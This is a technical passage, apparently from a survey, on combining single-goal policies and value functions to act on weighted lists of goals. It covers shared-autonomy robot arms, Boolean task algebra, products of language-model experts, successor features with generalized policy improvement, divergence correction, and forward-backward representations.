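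QMDP is more reasonable when information about the goal keeps arriving whatever the agent does. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applied it to a robot arm that a person steers with two joysticks. Only the person knows which object to grasp. Many earlier systems predicted the most likely object and helped with that one, often in proportion to their confidence. The new system estimates a probability for each object from the person's joystick movements. It then looks for a motion with a low average cost over all the objects, with a penalty for departing from the person's command.

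If all the objects are ahead of the hand, the robot can move forward before it knows which one the person wants. If the hand is midway between two equally likely objects, no motion helps with both and the robot gives no assistance. An agent acting alone could get stuck there, but here the person pushes a joystick, the probabilities shift, and the robot starts to help. Javdani and colleagues also see an advantage in QMDP never acting to gather information, since they expect a robot that keeps asking questions to frustrate people.

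Ten people with experience in robotics picked up three objects with this system and with a standard one that predicts a single object. They were significantly faster with the new system and used significantly less joystick input. However, their average willingness to use it was 4.1 on a seven-point scale, against 4.9 for the standard system, a difference that was not statistically significant. One participant recognized that the new system was faster but disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

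The approach also works for feeding. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), before the robot has inferred which bite of food a person wants, it turns its fork the right way and moves towards all the bites. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) mentions significant efficiency gains for grasping and feeding.

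### Deterministic moves and absorbing goals

When every action has a certain outcome and every goal is absorbing, a run can reach at most one goal. A run that reaches $g$ after $k$ steps scores $w_g\gamma^k$ on the list. The mixture optimum from state $s$ is therefore

$$M(s) = \max_g\, w_g\,\gamma^{k_g(s)},$$

where $k_g(s)$ is the length of the shortest path to $g$ that doesn't enter another goal. The factor $\gamma^{k_g(s)}$ is simply the single-goal value, as Reichlin, Vasco and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning from Sub-Optimal Data on Metric Spaces*, note for deterministic moves and an absorbing goal. The agent only has to multiply each single-goal value by its weight and take the largest result.

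This rule gets the agent out of the corridor. One step from the left end, the left end has value $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ and the right end has value $0.5 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.36$, so the agent keeps going left where the averaged-value agent turned back.

The single-goal values must come from an environment in which all the listed goals are absorbing. Suppose the weights are 20% hall and 80% kitchen, both rooms are absorbing, and the robot can reach the kitchen in two steps through the hall or in five steps by a detour. If the robot learned its kitchen value when it could walk through the hall, it takes the short route, gets stuck in the hall and scores $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. If it learned that value with the hall absorbing, it takes the detour and scores $0.8 \times 0.9^5 = 0.47$.

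If the robot can leave the hall, the maximum is slightly too low. It gives $0.8 \times 0.81 = 0.648$ for this list, but walking to the kitchen scores 0.666 because the robot also earns credit for its step in the hall.

The rule fails more seriously when outcomes are random. In the three-lever example, the largest weighted value is $0.5 \times 0.72 = 0.36$, below the mixture optimum of 0.45 from lever c. Maximizing over goals misses actions like lever c because it counts each plan's value for only one goal.

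For their robot arm, Javdani and colleagues treat each object as a goal with several acceptable grasp positions, 16 in one example. They average over objects because the person wants a particular one and will reveal which. Within an object, they use the position with the lowest remaining cost because any grasp will do. They prove that this second step is exact when moves are deterministic.

### Reaching any of several goals

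A similar rule applies to an agent that pays a price for departing from some default behaviour, such as moving at random. Let $c$ be the cost of each step, $\pi_0$ the default policy, and $\tau$ the price per unit of departure from it. Let $V_i(s)$ be the best total the agent can achieve when only goal $i$ is acceptable, including a reward on arrival. With deterministic moves and no discounting, $z_i(s) = e^{V_i(s)/\tau}$ satisfies

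$$z_i(s) = e^{-c/\tau} \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\, z_i(s_a),$$

where $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. Unlike the ordinary Bellman equation, this one contains no maximum. It is linear, so the solutions for single goals can be added:

$$V(s) = \tau \log \sum_i w_i\, e^{V_i(s)/\tau}.$$

This is a soft maximum, in which the largest term dominates, and it becomes an ordinary maximum as $\tau$ approaches zero. Todorov developed this way of composing solutions in papers from 2006 and 2009, for a model in which the agent can directly adjust the probabilities of the next state. With ordinary actions that have random outcomes, or with discounting, the equation is no longer linear.

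The agent doesn't get stuck between goals, because at each step it mixes the single-goal policies in proportion to $w_i z_i(s)$, and each policy's share rises as the agent approaches that policy's goal. In the corridor, if the weights are equal, the default policy moves left or right at random, and the step cost equals $\tau$, then the policy for the right end has 97% of the mix one position to the right of the middle. From there, the agent turns back only 7% of the time.

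The weights in this formula, however, work differently from those in a weighted list, because multiplying $e^{V_i/\tau}$ by $w_i$ is the same as adding $\tau \log w_i$ to the reward on arrival. A goal with weight 0.99 gets only $4.6\,\tau$ more reward than one with weight 0.01, and when $\tau$ is small the agent nearly ignores the difference. The soft maximum suits the instruction "reach any of these" better than an instruction with carefully chosen weights.

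Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, trace how later work built on this idea. In 2019, van Niekerk and colleagues showed that "or" combinations are exact in soft Q-learning, which rewards an agent for varying its actions, whereas standard reinforcement learning gives only bounds. Haarnoja and colleagues approximated the harder "and" combinations in 2018 by averaging soft values, and Hunt and colleagues later proposed corrections.

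In 2020, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman introduced Boolean task algebra, which handles "or", "and" and "not" exactly without the penalty for departing from a default. It assumes deterministic moves, no discounting, and a fixed set of absorbing goals that all tasks share. In its simplest form, each goal is either wanted or unwanted in a given task, and reaching it gives a high or low reward accordingly. The agent learns extended values $Q(s,g,a)$, which measure how well it can do by pursuing $g$, with a large penalty for ending in any other goal.

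To combine two tasks with "or", the agent takes the larger of their extended values for each goal, state and action. For "and", it takes the smaller. For "not", it adds the values for the task where every goal is wanted to those for the task where none is, then subtracts the values for the negated task. It then chooses the action with the largest value over all the goals. "Blue and square" means reaching a blue square, not visiting a blue object and then a square one.

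The original method learned these two extreme tasks plus about $\log_2 n$ others for $n$ goals. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that the extreme tasks are enough. The best path to a goal doesn't depend on whether that goal is desired in the task, so the extended value is always the same reward collected along the path plus one of two arrival rewards. For any new task, the agent can find the set of desired goals with ordinary set operations and copy each goal's values from the matching table. With 16 goals, it needs two learned value functions instead of six.

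The experimenters tested this in grids of rooms with 4, 8 and 16 goals. Both methods found optimal policies with enough training, but the two-function method found them sooner and combined tasks faster. In a game where the agent collects coloured shapes using only images, both reached a similar final return, and the two-function method needed less training in total. When the agent's moves in the room grids slipped at random, both methods stayed close to optimal at low slip rates and moved further from it as slipping increased.

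The paper also contains a counterexample with random outcomes that resembles the three levers. Each non-empty set of goals has one action, which leads to a random member of that set. The action for a set of size $m$ has a penalty of $0.5/m^2$, so more precise actions have larger penalties. If there are two goals and both are wanted, an action aimed at one of them gives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, while the action for the pair gives $1 - 0.125 = 0.875$. If only one goal is wanted, the action for that goal is best. With $n$ goals, each of the $2^n - 1$ possible sets of wanted goals has a different best action, so ten goals require 1,023 actions, and no small collection of single-goal policies contains all of them.

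### Products of policies in language models

Language-model developers face a similar problem when they want one model to satisfy several weighted rewards, such as helpfulness and brevity. After its initial training, a model usually goes through reinforcement learning that raises a reward $r(y)$ for its response $y$ while keeping it close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a given prompt, the objective is

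$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over responses from $\pi$. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi_r(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

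where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the optimum. If the reward is a weighted sum $\sum_k w_k r_k$, its exponential is a product, and each factor $e^{r_k/\beta}$ is proportional to $\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $\pi_k$ is the best policy for $r_k$ alone. With weights that sum to one, the reference model cancels:

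$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\prod_k\left(\frac{\pi_k(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{w_k} = \prod_k \pi_k(y)^{w_k}.$$

This product can favor compromises that the single-reward policies rarely choose. Suppose there are three possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with the same rewards as the three levers: 0.72 and 0 for a, 0 and 0.72 for b, and 0.45 and 0.45 for c. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal weights, the policies are as follows.

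| Policy | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the first reward | 93.6% | 0.1% | 6.3% |
| Best for the second reward | 0.1% | 93.6% | 6.3% |
| Draw one of these and follow it | 46.9% | 46.9% | 6.3% |
| Product of the two | 22.4% | 22.4% | 55.2% |

The calculation treats a response as a single choice. The model can give each complete response any probability, so it can match the product. If chance partly determined the outcome, as in most environments outside text, the model might be unable to produce the required distribution.

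*Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (Urain, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses products to control robot arms. Older controllers add a motion towards the target to one away from an obstacle, and the two can cancel out or make the arm oscillate. A product favours motions that are acceptable for both goals. But the argument for complete responses doesn't by itself justify this method, because the controller chooses again at every moment.

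A language model also makes many choices, since it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Computing the exact product would require adding up the probabilities of all possible responses. A practical system instead multiplies the models' probabilities for the next token, rescales them to sum to one, and repeats. This can give a different distribution because, with rescaling at each step, disagreement between the models about later tokens doesn't lower the probability of earlier ones.

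For example, suppose two models each give the opening words X and Y equal probability. Their predictions are identical after X, but after Y one model continues with A 99% of the time and the other with B 99% of the time. Multiplying token by token with equal weights gives X and Y a 50% chance each. The exact product gives X 83%, because every complete response that begins with Y is unlikely under one of the models. Like the averaged-value agent, the token-by-token method doesn't account for a conflict until it reaches the step where the conflict occurs.

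Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, tested how closely the token-by-token product matches a model trained directly on the weighted reward. They trained small language models as separate experts, each on one reward, and then combined them. On mathematics problems with rewards for correctness and length, the combination's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained model's, and its average response length was within 15 tokens. The best single expert was off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens.

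With experts trained on learned reward models, the combination recovered 78% to 108% of the directly trained model's gain in reward. Hamidieh and colleagues also used 20 simple rewards, such as formality and readability, and combined up to 16 at once. With these rewards, the plain product changed the reference model too little. The training methods had discarded the scale of each reward, so the directly trained model moved as far from the reference as any expert did. The experts' changes, however, partly cancelled when averaged. Strengthening the combined change raised recovery to between 83% and 100%.

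Getting the same reward doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. When the experts had learned from their own fresh responses, the combination was closer to the trained model than the reference model was for all 43 combined rewards. When they had learned from fixed pairs of responses, this was true for only 13 of 32. In one set of experiments with the simple rewards, using only the expert with the largest weight matched the trained model's reward about as well as the product did.

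They checked whether the token-by-token shortcut caused the remaining errors. For three combined rewards, each at two strengths, they reweighted sampled responses to estimate the exact product. The exact product clearly differed from the shortcut's distribution, especially with more experts, but the average reward barely changed. In all six tests, the exact product was further from the trained model than the shortcut was. The mathematical optimum therefore doesn't perfectly predict how a real model behaves, since training may stop well short of it.

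The experts could sometimes be combined to predict the effect of a reward outside their own set. The method scores a few sample responses with the new reward and fits weights so that the experts' weighted changes in log-probability reproduce those scores. Predictions were more reliable when the weights also fit further samples well. Three of the 23 predictions with a good fit both recovered less than half of the reward gain and ended no closer to the trained model than the reference was, compared with 15 of the 27 with a poor fit.

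## Bounding and correcting the averaging error

When no exact case applies, an agent can still use its stored single-goal solutions to compute a range that must contain the mixture optimum, and to act at least as well as its best stored policy. With extra training, it can also learn how much the average overestimates the optimum and subtract the excess.

### Bounds from stored policies

Suppose the agent has stored a policy $\pi_g$ for each of $n$ goals, each one the best for its own goal. No stored policy can beat the mixture optimum $M$, and $M$ can't exceed the informed value, so

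$$\max_i \sum_g w_g\, d^{\pi_i}(g) \;\le\; M \;\le\; \sum_g w_g\, d^{\pi_g}(g).$$

The earlier argument for $I$ and $M$ also shows that the right side is at most $n$ times the left. For the three levers, the bounds are 0.36 and 0.72, and the mixture optimum is 0.45.

The same inequality holds for each action. An action's lower bound is the score on the list that the agent gets by taking that action and then following the most suitable stored policy. Its upper bound is the averaged value. The numbers below include "wait" as a fourth lever.

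| Action | Lower bound | True value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a or b | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Pull c | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Wait | 0.324 | 0.405 | 0.648 |

The upper and lower bounds are equal for the three real levers, because the agent has nothing left to decide after pulling one. The agent can therefore discard a and b, but it can't discard waiting, because the upper bound for waiting is above 0.45. An agent that follows the upper bounds waits forever, while one that follows the lower bounds pulls lever c.

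The lower bounds also depend on how much time the policy for A spends in B, which a table of single-goal values doesn't contain. With only that table, the agent can count one goal per plan and ignore the rest. This lowers the bound for lever c to 0.225, so the agent would pull a or b.

### Successor features and generalized policy improvement

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, store the missing information in a compact form. They describe each step by a list of features $\phi$ and assume that every reward of interest is a weighted sum $\phi \cdot w$. The successor features of a policy are its expected discounted feature totals:

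$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t \phi_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big], \qquad Q^\pi_w(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w.$$

For a weighted list, the natural choice is one feature per goal, equal to one while the agent is in that goal and zero otherwise. The successor features, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, are then the policy's occupancies of the listed goals. Successor features obey a Bellman equation with the features in place of the reward, so ordinary value-learning methods can learn them. To evaluate a stored policy on a new list, the agent only has to multiply each goal's successor feature by the goal's weight and add the results.

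Generalized policy improvement uses these evaluations to choose actions:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}_w(s,a).$$

This policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as every stored policy, from every state. To see why, suppose the agent takes an action and then follows whichever stored policy has the highest value from the next state. This can't be worse than following a stored policy picked in advance. The same argument applies at every later step, so choosing again each time never lowers the value. If the stored values are off by up to $\epsilon$, the policy's value can fall below that of the best stored policy by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

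The new policy can also take actions that no stored policy takes. Neither of the two stored policies ever pulls lever c, but the agent can evaluate pulling it, and does pull it because its score of 0.45 is higher than 0.36. In the corridor, the agent walks to one end and stays, like the agent that follows the largest weighted single-goal value.

It can still miss a better plan. Move lever c to a side room, one step away from levers a and b. The best plan is now to walk to the side room and pull c, which scores 0.405. From there, however, both stored policies would walk straight back to their own lever, since 80% two steps away beats 50% one step away. The agent therefore scores a visit to the side room as a wasted trip, worth 0.29, and pulls a or b for 0.36. It would pull c if it were already in the side room, but it never goes. Generalized policy improvement considers one departure from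 the stored policies at a time, and this plan needs two in a row. (The averaged-value agent does worse still, and shuttles between the rooms forever.)

How far can the result be from the optimum? Let $\delta$ be the largest difference, in any state, between the new reward and the reward for which a stored policy is best. Switching from the new reward to the stored one changes any policy's reward by at most $\delta$ per step. The stored policy is best under the stored reward, and switching back costs at most another $\delta$, so it falls short of the new optimum by at most $2\delta$ per step. With features, $\delta$ is at most the distance between the two weightings times the largest feature length, $\phi_{\max}$. Barreto and colleagues arrive at

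$$Q^*_w(s,a) - Q^\pi_w(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \epsilon\Big),$$

where the $w_j$ are the weightings for which the agent has stored a best policy. In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019), the analysis works with $\delta$ directly, so it also covers rewards that are not weighted sums of the features.

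The bound is useful only when a stored weighting is close to the list the agent receives. For the three levers, it allows a shortfall of 1.41 in units of occupancy, even though no score exceeds one and the actual shortfall is zero. Guaranteeing a score within 0.05 of the optimum requires a stored weighting within 0.025 of each list the agent might receive, which takes 29 policies for two goals and more than 400 for three.

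The method did much better in experiments than this suggests. In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms collecting objects of three classes, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks. It kept its old policies and went on learning. Its average return was more than double that of another method that reuses old policies, and that method's return was roughly double that of ordinary Q-learning. In the other experiment, a simulated arm had 12 possible targets and trained on only four. Training on one target also improved its performance on the rest, including the eight it never trained on.

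All this assumes the environment stays the same. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) extends the bound to cases where the transition probabilities change by adding two terms, one for the size of the change and another for predictions that follow the new environment only for the first step.

### Averaging with an entropy bonus

For some agents, there is a bound on the averaging error that depends on how much the stored policies conflict. Entropy-regularized control gives an agent a bonus for keeping its behaviour random. In each state it receives $\alpha$ times the entropy of its policy, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, on top of the reward. This amounts to charging it for departing from uniformly random actions, like the default policy in Todorov's work. The best policy and the value of a state are then

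$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

Averaging the values of two tasks therefore multiplies their policies together, as in the language-model example.

Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, analyse this average for two equally weighted tasks. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\bar Q = \tfrac12(Q_1 + Q_2)$, they prove that the optimal value $Q^*$ for the combined task satisfies

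$$\bar Q(s,a) \;\ge\; Q^*(s,a) \;\ge\; \bar Q(s,a) - C^*(s,a),$$

where $C^*$ is the solution of

$$C(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[D_{1/2}\big(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot \mid s')\big) + \max_{a'} C(s',a')\Big].$$

The Rényi divergence of order one half, $D_{1/2}$, is $-2\log\sum_a \sqrt{\pi_1(a \mid s)\,\pi_2(a \mid s)}$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and infinite when they have no action in common. The equation for $C$ is an ordinary Bellman equation with this divergence as its reward, so $C^*$ is the total divergence an adversary could collect by steering the agent, from its next state on, into the states where the two policies conflict most. $C^*$ plays the same role as the disagreement bonus that traps the averaged-value agent at the levers.

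A second theorem shows that by acting on the average, the agent loses at most the discounted sum of $C^*$ along the combined policy's path, so conflicts in states it never approaches do no harm. Haarnoja and colleagues expect this bound to be quite loose. It is useless for deterministic policies, because their divergence is infinite wherever they choose different actions. Stochastic policies overlap more, so they should combine better.

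A simulated arm learned separately to push a cylinder to a given horizontal position and to a given vertical position. The averaged values were then used to push it to a point that matched both. For three such points, the average error was 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15, compared with 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18 for policies trained on the combined task. Averaging also worked reasonably well for an algorithm with deterministic policies, to which the guarantee doesn't apply, with errors between 0.09 and 0.19. A third algorithm, restricted to a simple form of value function, had errors of 0.02 at one point and 0.43 at another.

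They also trained one policy to stack Lego blocks with a real robot arm, in less than two hours, and another to avoid an obstacle. In ten attempts with the obstacle in place, the stacking policy hit it every time but still stacked the blocks in three. The avoidance policy never stacked them. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks all ten times. These goals suited averaging because a single motion could satisfy both, and the avoidance policy already had a reward for moving towards the target block.

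### The exact correction

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, replace the bound with an equation. For two tasks with weights $b$ and $1-b$, the optimal value is exactly

$$Q^*_b(s,a) = b\,Q_1(s,a) + (1-b)\,Q_2(s,a) - C_b(s,a),$$

where, for a finite set of actions,

$$C_b(s,a) = -\alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\log\sum_{a'} \pi_1(a' \mid s')^b\, \pi_2(a' \mid s')^{1-b}\, e^{-C_b(s',a')/\alpha}\Big].$$

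This follows from writing each stored policy as $\pi_i = e^{(Q_i - V_i)/\alpha}$ and substituting the corrected average into the Bellman equation for the combined task. The value of the next state then splits into $bV_1 + (1-b)V_2$, which reproduces the average, and a remainder containing the logarithm, which has to equal the correction.

Suppose an agent is one forced step away from the three levers, with equal weights, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Each goal's policy nearly always pulls that goal's lever, as in the earlier example with three responses, so the sum inside the logarithm is 0.114. The correction is $-0.1 \times 0.9 \times \log 0.114 = 0.195$. Subtracting it lowers the average from 0.654 to the true value of 0.459, including the entropy bonus. The earlier bound on the error is 0.391, exactly twice the actual error, because the exact recursion contains only half the divergence.

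The agent learns $C_b$ by temporal-difference learning on recorded experience. A network takes the state, the action and the weight $b$ as inputs, and each update draws a new $b$ at random, so one network covers every weighting of the two tasks. Training needs the stored policies but no rewards, whereas an agent that learns successor features must observe every feature during training. A version that needs less computation learns the correction only for $b = \tfrac12$ and multiplies it by $4b(1-b)$ for other weights. This would be correct if both policies were bell curves of equal width and the correction didn't depend on the action. Neither condition is generally true, but the agent can limit the resulting error by never letting the corrected value fall below the lower bound from generalized policy improvement. Hunt and colleagues prove an entropy-regularized version of this bound.

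The comparison used an 8 by 8 grid where the agent moves diagonally. In the first task, one goal rewards being on the left and the other rewards being on the right. These goals are incompatible, so the best plan is close to one of the stored policies, and generalized policy improvement does well. Averaging doesn't move the agent consistently toward either side. In the second task, the goals are left and up. Averaging moves the agent toward the upper-left corner, which satisfies both goals, while generalized policy improvement doesn't reliably take advantage of the overlap.

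Both methods fail on the third, "tricky" task. In the bottom-left corner, each goal has its own places that give a reward of 1 per step for that goal and nothing for the other. The top-right corner gives 0.75 for both. With equal weights, the agent should go to the top right, where it can get 0.75 per step, compared with at most 0.5 at the bottom left. But the bottom left is better for each goal alone, so both stored policies go there. Generalized policy improvement fails as it did with the side room, because a stored policy would turn back after one step towards the top right. The average fails because it counts the full reward for both goals at the bottom left, giving 1 per step instead of 0.5. The two policies agree over most of the grid and conflict only near that corner, so checking whether they agree on the next action would not reveal the problem. The learned correction accounts for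 the later conflict, and the corrected agent was optimal in all three tasks.

Hunt and colleagues also tested the tricky task with simulated bodies, keeping the rewards of 1 and 0.75. The bodies were a point that moves in a plane, a five-joint arm, a jumping ball with three degrees of freedom and a four-legged "ant" with eight. Each method used the same experience and stored policies, with three training runs for the ball and five for the others. For comparison, they trained a value function that takes the weight $b$ as an input and learns the combined task directly. The table gives the usual outcome at equal weights.

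| Body | Policy improvement | Averaging | Corrected average | Weight as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Misses the shared place | Misses | Reaches it | Reaches it |
| Arm | Mostly misses | Mostly misses | Reaches it | Reaches it |
| Jumping ball | Mostly reaches it | Misses | Mostly reaches it | Mostly reaches it |
| Ant | Reaches it | Misses | Reaches it | Misses |

Generalized policy improvement did better here than on the grid, but its results depended noticeably on $\alpha$. The correction that takes less compute nearly matched the full one except for the moving point, where adding the lower bound closed most of the gap. When the ant had two incompatible goals, the corrected average matched generalized policy improvement and did much better than plain averaging. The correction is exact only if the network learns it exactly, so these results are better evidence of its practical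 value than the theorem is.

### Bounds for other combinations

*Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) extends the bounds to many ways of combining rewards, with or without an entropy bonus and with random transitions. If the new reward is the larger of two stored rewards at every step, its optimal value is at least the larger of the two stored values. If the new reward is the smaller of the two at every step, its optimal value is at most the smaller stored value. For a weighted sum, the paper shows that the averaged value is an upper bound, as Nemecek and Parr had in 2021.

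Each bound has a partner on the other side, which comes from solving an auxiliary task. For a weighted list without an entropy bonus, the reward in the auxiliary task works out to be the disagreement bonus $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\delta(s')]$ from the earlier analysis of averaging. If $\hat C$ is the most of this bonus that any policy could collect, then

$$\bar Q(s,a) - \hat C(s,a) \;\le\; Q_w(s,a) \;\le\; \bar Q(s,a).$$

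At the levers, pulling a, b or c collects no bonus, so the bounds for these actions are exact. Waiting forever has an averaged value of 0.648, all of it from the bonus, so its lower bound is zero, which is worse than the 0.324 obtained from the stored policies. Solving the auxiliary task also takes about as much work as solving the original. A cruder alternative is to divide the largest one-step bonus by $1-\gamma$, which gives the same 0.648 here.

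The loss from acting on the average also has a bound, but that bound adds $\hat C$ at every step. For the agent that waits forever, the bound is 5.8, although the actual loss is 0.405 and no score can exceed one.

These bounds may be more useful for speeding up training on the new task than for replacing it. Adamczyk and colleagues trained a deep Q-network to reach either the left or the bottom side of a 6 by 6 grid, with a lower bound taken from the two stored solutions. Penalizing the network for values below the bound eliminated those values soonest. Applying the bound only when choosing actions also gave high scores, but the network's own values stayed wrong long after its behaviour had settled.

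### Which policies to store

Generalized policy improvement would solve the side-room problem if the agent had also stored the policy that walks over and pulls lever c. A finite set of policies is enough for every weighting. Each policy has a list of occupancies, one per goal, which is a point in $n$-dimensional space. The achievable points form a convex shape with a finite number of corners, and a weighted sum always reaches its maximum at a corner, so the agent needs only one policy per corner. Such a set is called a convex coverage set. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) proves that generalized policy improvement over a convex coverage set is optimal for every weighting.

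Their method finds the set by training only on weightings where the stored policies tie. For the original three levers, it first solves A alone and B alone. Levers a and b tie at 50/50, so it trains there next and finds lever c. Now c ties with a when A has weight 0.625, and with b when A has weight 0.375. Training at these two weightings finds nothing better, so the set is complete after five rounds. The error of a set of policies is always largest at one of its ties, so checking the ties is enough.

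The agent may not need to store the whole coverage set. In a standard test where a submarine must balance treasure against time, generalized policy improvement produced every policy in the coverage set from three stored policies. With a simulated arm and four targets, the method solved the problem after training five policies, while competing methods still performed worse after training three times as many.

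However, the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of goals. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (Yang, 2026) proves that an agent that picks one complete policy from a library and follows it needs a policy for every corner, even if the policies can randomize. In a version of Yang's example, an agent walks through ten rooms and visits one of two goals in each, for 20 goals in total. The best route visits the higher-weighted goal in every room. Each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ routes is the only best one for some weighting.

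An agent that can plan after it sees the weights doesn't need to store all these routes. Yang studies how few first actions such an agent has to keep available, and in examples like this one a single first action is enough. But finding the smallest sufficient set of first actions can be extremely hard in general, and the agent needs a map of the environment to plan.

An agent can also use fewer policies if it changes the weights as it acts. An option keyboard is a learned meta-policy that takes the current state and the user's weights and outputs temporary weights for generalized policy improvement. In the ten rooms, one stored policy is enough, because the meta-policy can put all the weight on the goal to pursue next. With the side room, the two single-goal policies are enough. At the start, the meta-policy gives both goals negative weight, which makes walking away from levers a and b the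 least bad action. In the side room, it switches to equal positive weights, and the agent pulls lever c.

In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) give a method for choosing the stored policies and training the meta-policy. They prove that the result is optimal for every weighting and never needs more stored policies than the coverage set. In a mining task with three reward features, two or three policies were nearly optimal. In a task where a robot arm moves a block among two, four, six or eight target locations, the method's lead over the 2022 approach grew with the number of targets, even though half of its training went to the meta-policy. But the meta-policy still has to train on weightings where policies tie until no such weightings remain, and their number can grow with the coverage set. The method therefore reduces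 policy storage partly by adding meta-policy training.

### Costs as goals multiply

Once trained, none of these methods has to train again when a new list arrives, but they differ in what they need beforehand.

| Method | Needed for $n$ goals | Guarantee with exact learning |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | $n$ value functions | Upper bound on value; the policy can score zero |
| Generalized policy improvement | $n$ policies, each with $n$ successor features | At least as good as the best stored policy |
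| Divergence correction | $n$ value functions and a correction for every weighting | Optimal, with an entropy bonus |
| Policy improvement over a coverage set | One policy per corner, possibly exponentially many | Optimal |
| Option keyboard | At most as many policies, plus a trained meta-policy | Optimal |

With ten goals, generalized policy improvement needs 100 predictions for each action it considers, which takes little compute. Divergence correction needs 45 networks to cover every pair of goals, and these only handle lists of two goals. A list of all ten needs a correction that depends on nine independent weights and has a target that depends on all ten policies. Hunt and colleagues give the formula for any number of goals but suggest that generalized policy improvement may be more practical for large combinations.

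## Agents that accept the whole weighting as their task

Before anyone has chosen a goal, an agent can also learn a large family of policies and a rule for picking the right one for any reward function it later receives. A weighted list of goals is a reward function, so this agent can take the whole list as its task without storing a policy for each goal. The forward-backward representation of Touati and Ollivier works this way.

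### Two functions and a task vector

The family has one policy $\pi_z$ for each task vector $z$, which is a list of $d$ numbers. The forward function $F(s,a,z)$ describes where the agent will spend its time if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi_z$. The backward function $B(s')$ describes the ways of getting to $s'$. Both functions output $d$ numbers, and training aims to satisfy two conditions for every $z$:

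$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z, \qquad M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') = F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

Here $M^{\pi_z}$ is the successor measure, $\rho(s')$ is the share of the training data that comes from state $s'$, and $F^\top B$ is the dot product of the two vectors. The second condition therefore uses pairs of short vectors to factorize a huge table of the discounted time each policy spends in each state.

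When a reward function $r$ arrives, the agent computes

$$z_r = \sum_s \rho(s)\, r(s)\, B(s),$$

which is the average of $r(s)B(s)$ over the training data, and follows $\pi_{z_r}$. It does no further training or planning.

The proof that this policy is optimal is short. For a fixed policy, action values are linear in the reward, so for any $z$

$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\, r(s') = F(s,a,z)^\top \sum_{s'} \rho(s')\, r(s')\, B(s') = F(s,a,z)^\top z_r.$$

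When $z = z_r$, the action values of $\pi_{z_r}$ are $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$, and by the first condition $\pi_{z_r}$ takes the action that maximizes them. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own values satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, so it is optimal. This argument covers every reward function, whereas empathic planning uses it only for the list it trained on.

### Adding before choosing

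Let $z_g = \rho(g)B(g)$ be the task vector for a reward of one in goal $g$. The task vector for a weighted list is then $z_w = \sum_g w_g z_g$, because $z_r$ is linear in the reward. Compare the two ways of scoring an action:

$$\text{averaged values: } \sum_g w_g\, F(s,a,z_g)^\top z_g, \qquad \text{forward-backward: } F(s,a,z_w)^\top z_w.$$

The first formula uses a different policy for each goal and then adds the results. The second adds the goals first, which selects a single policy, and then evaluates that policy on all of them.

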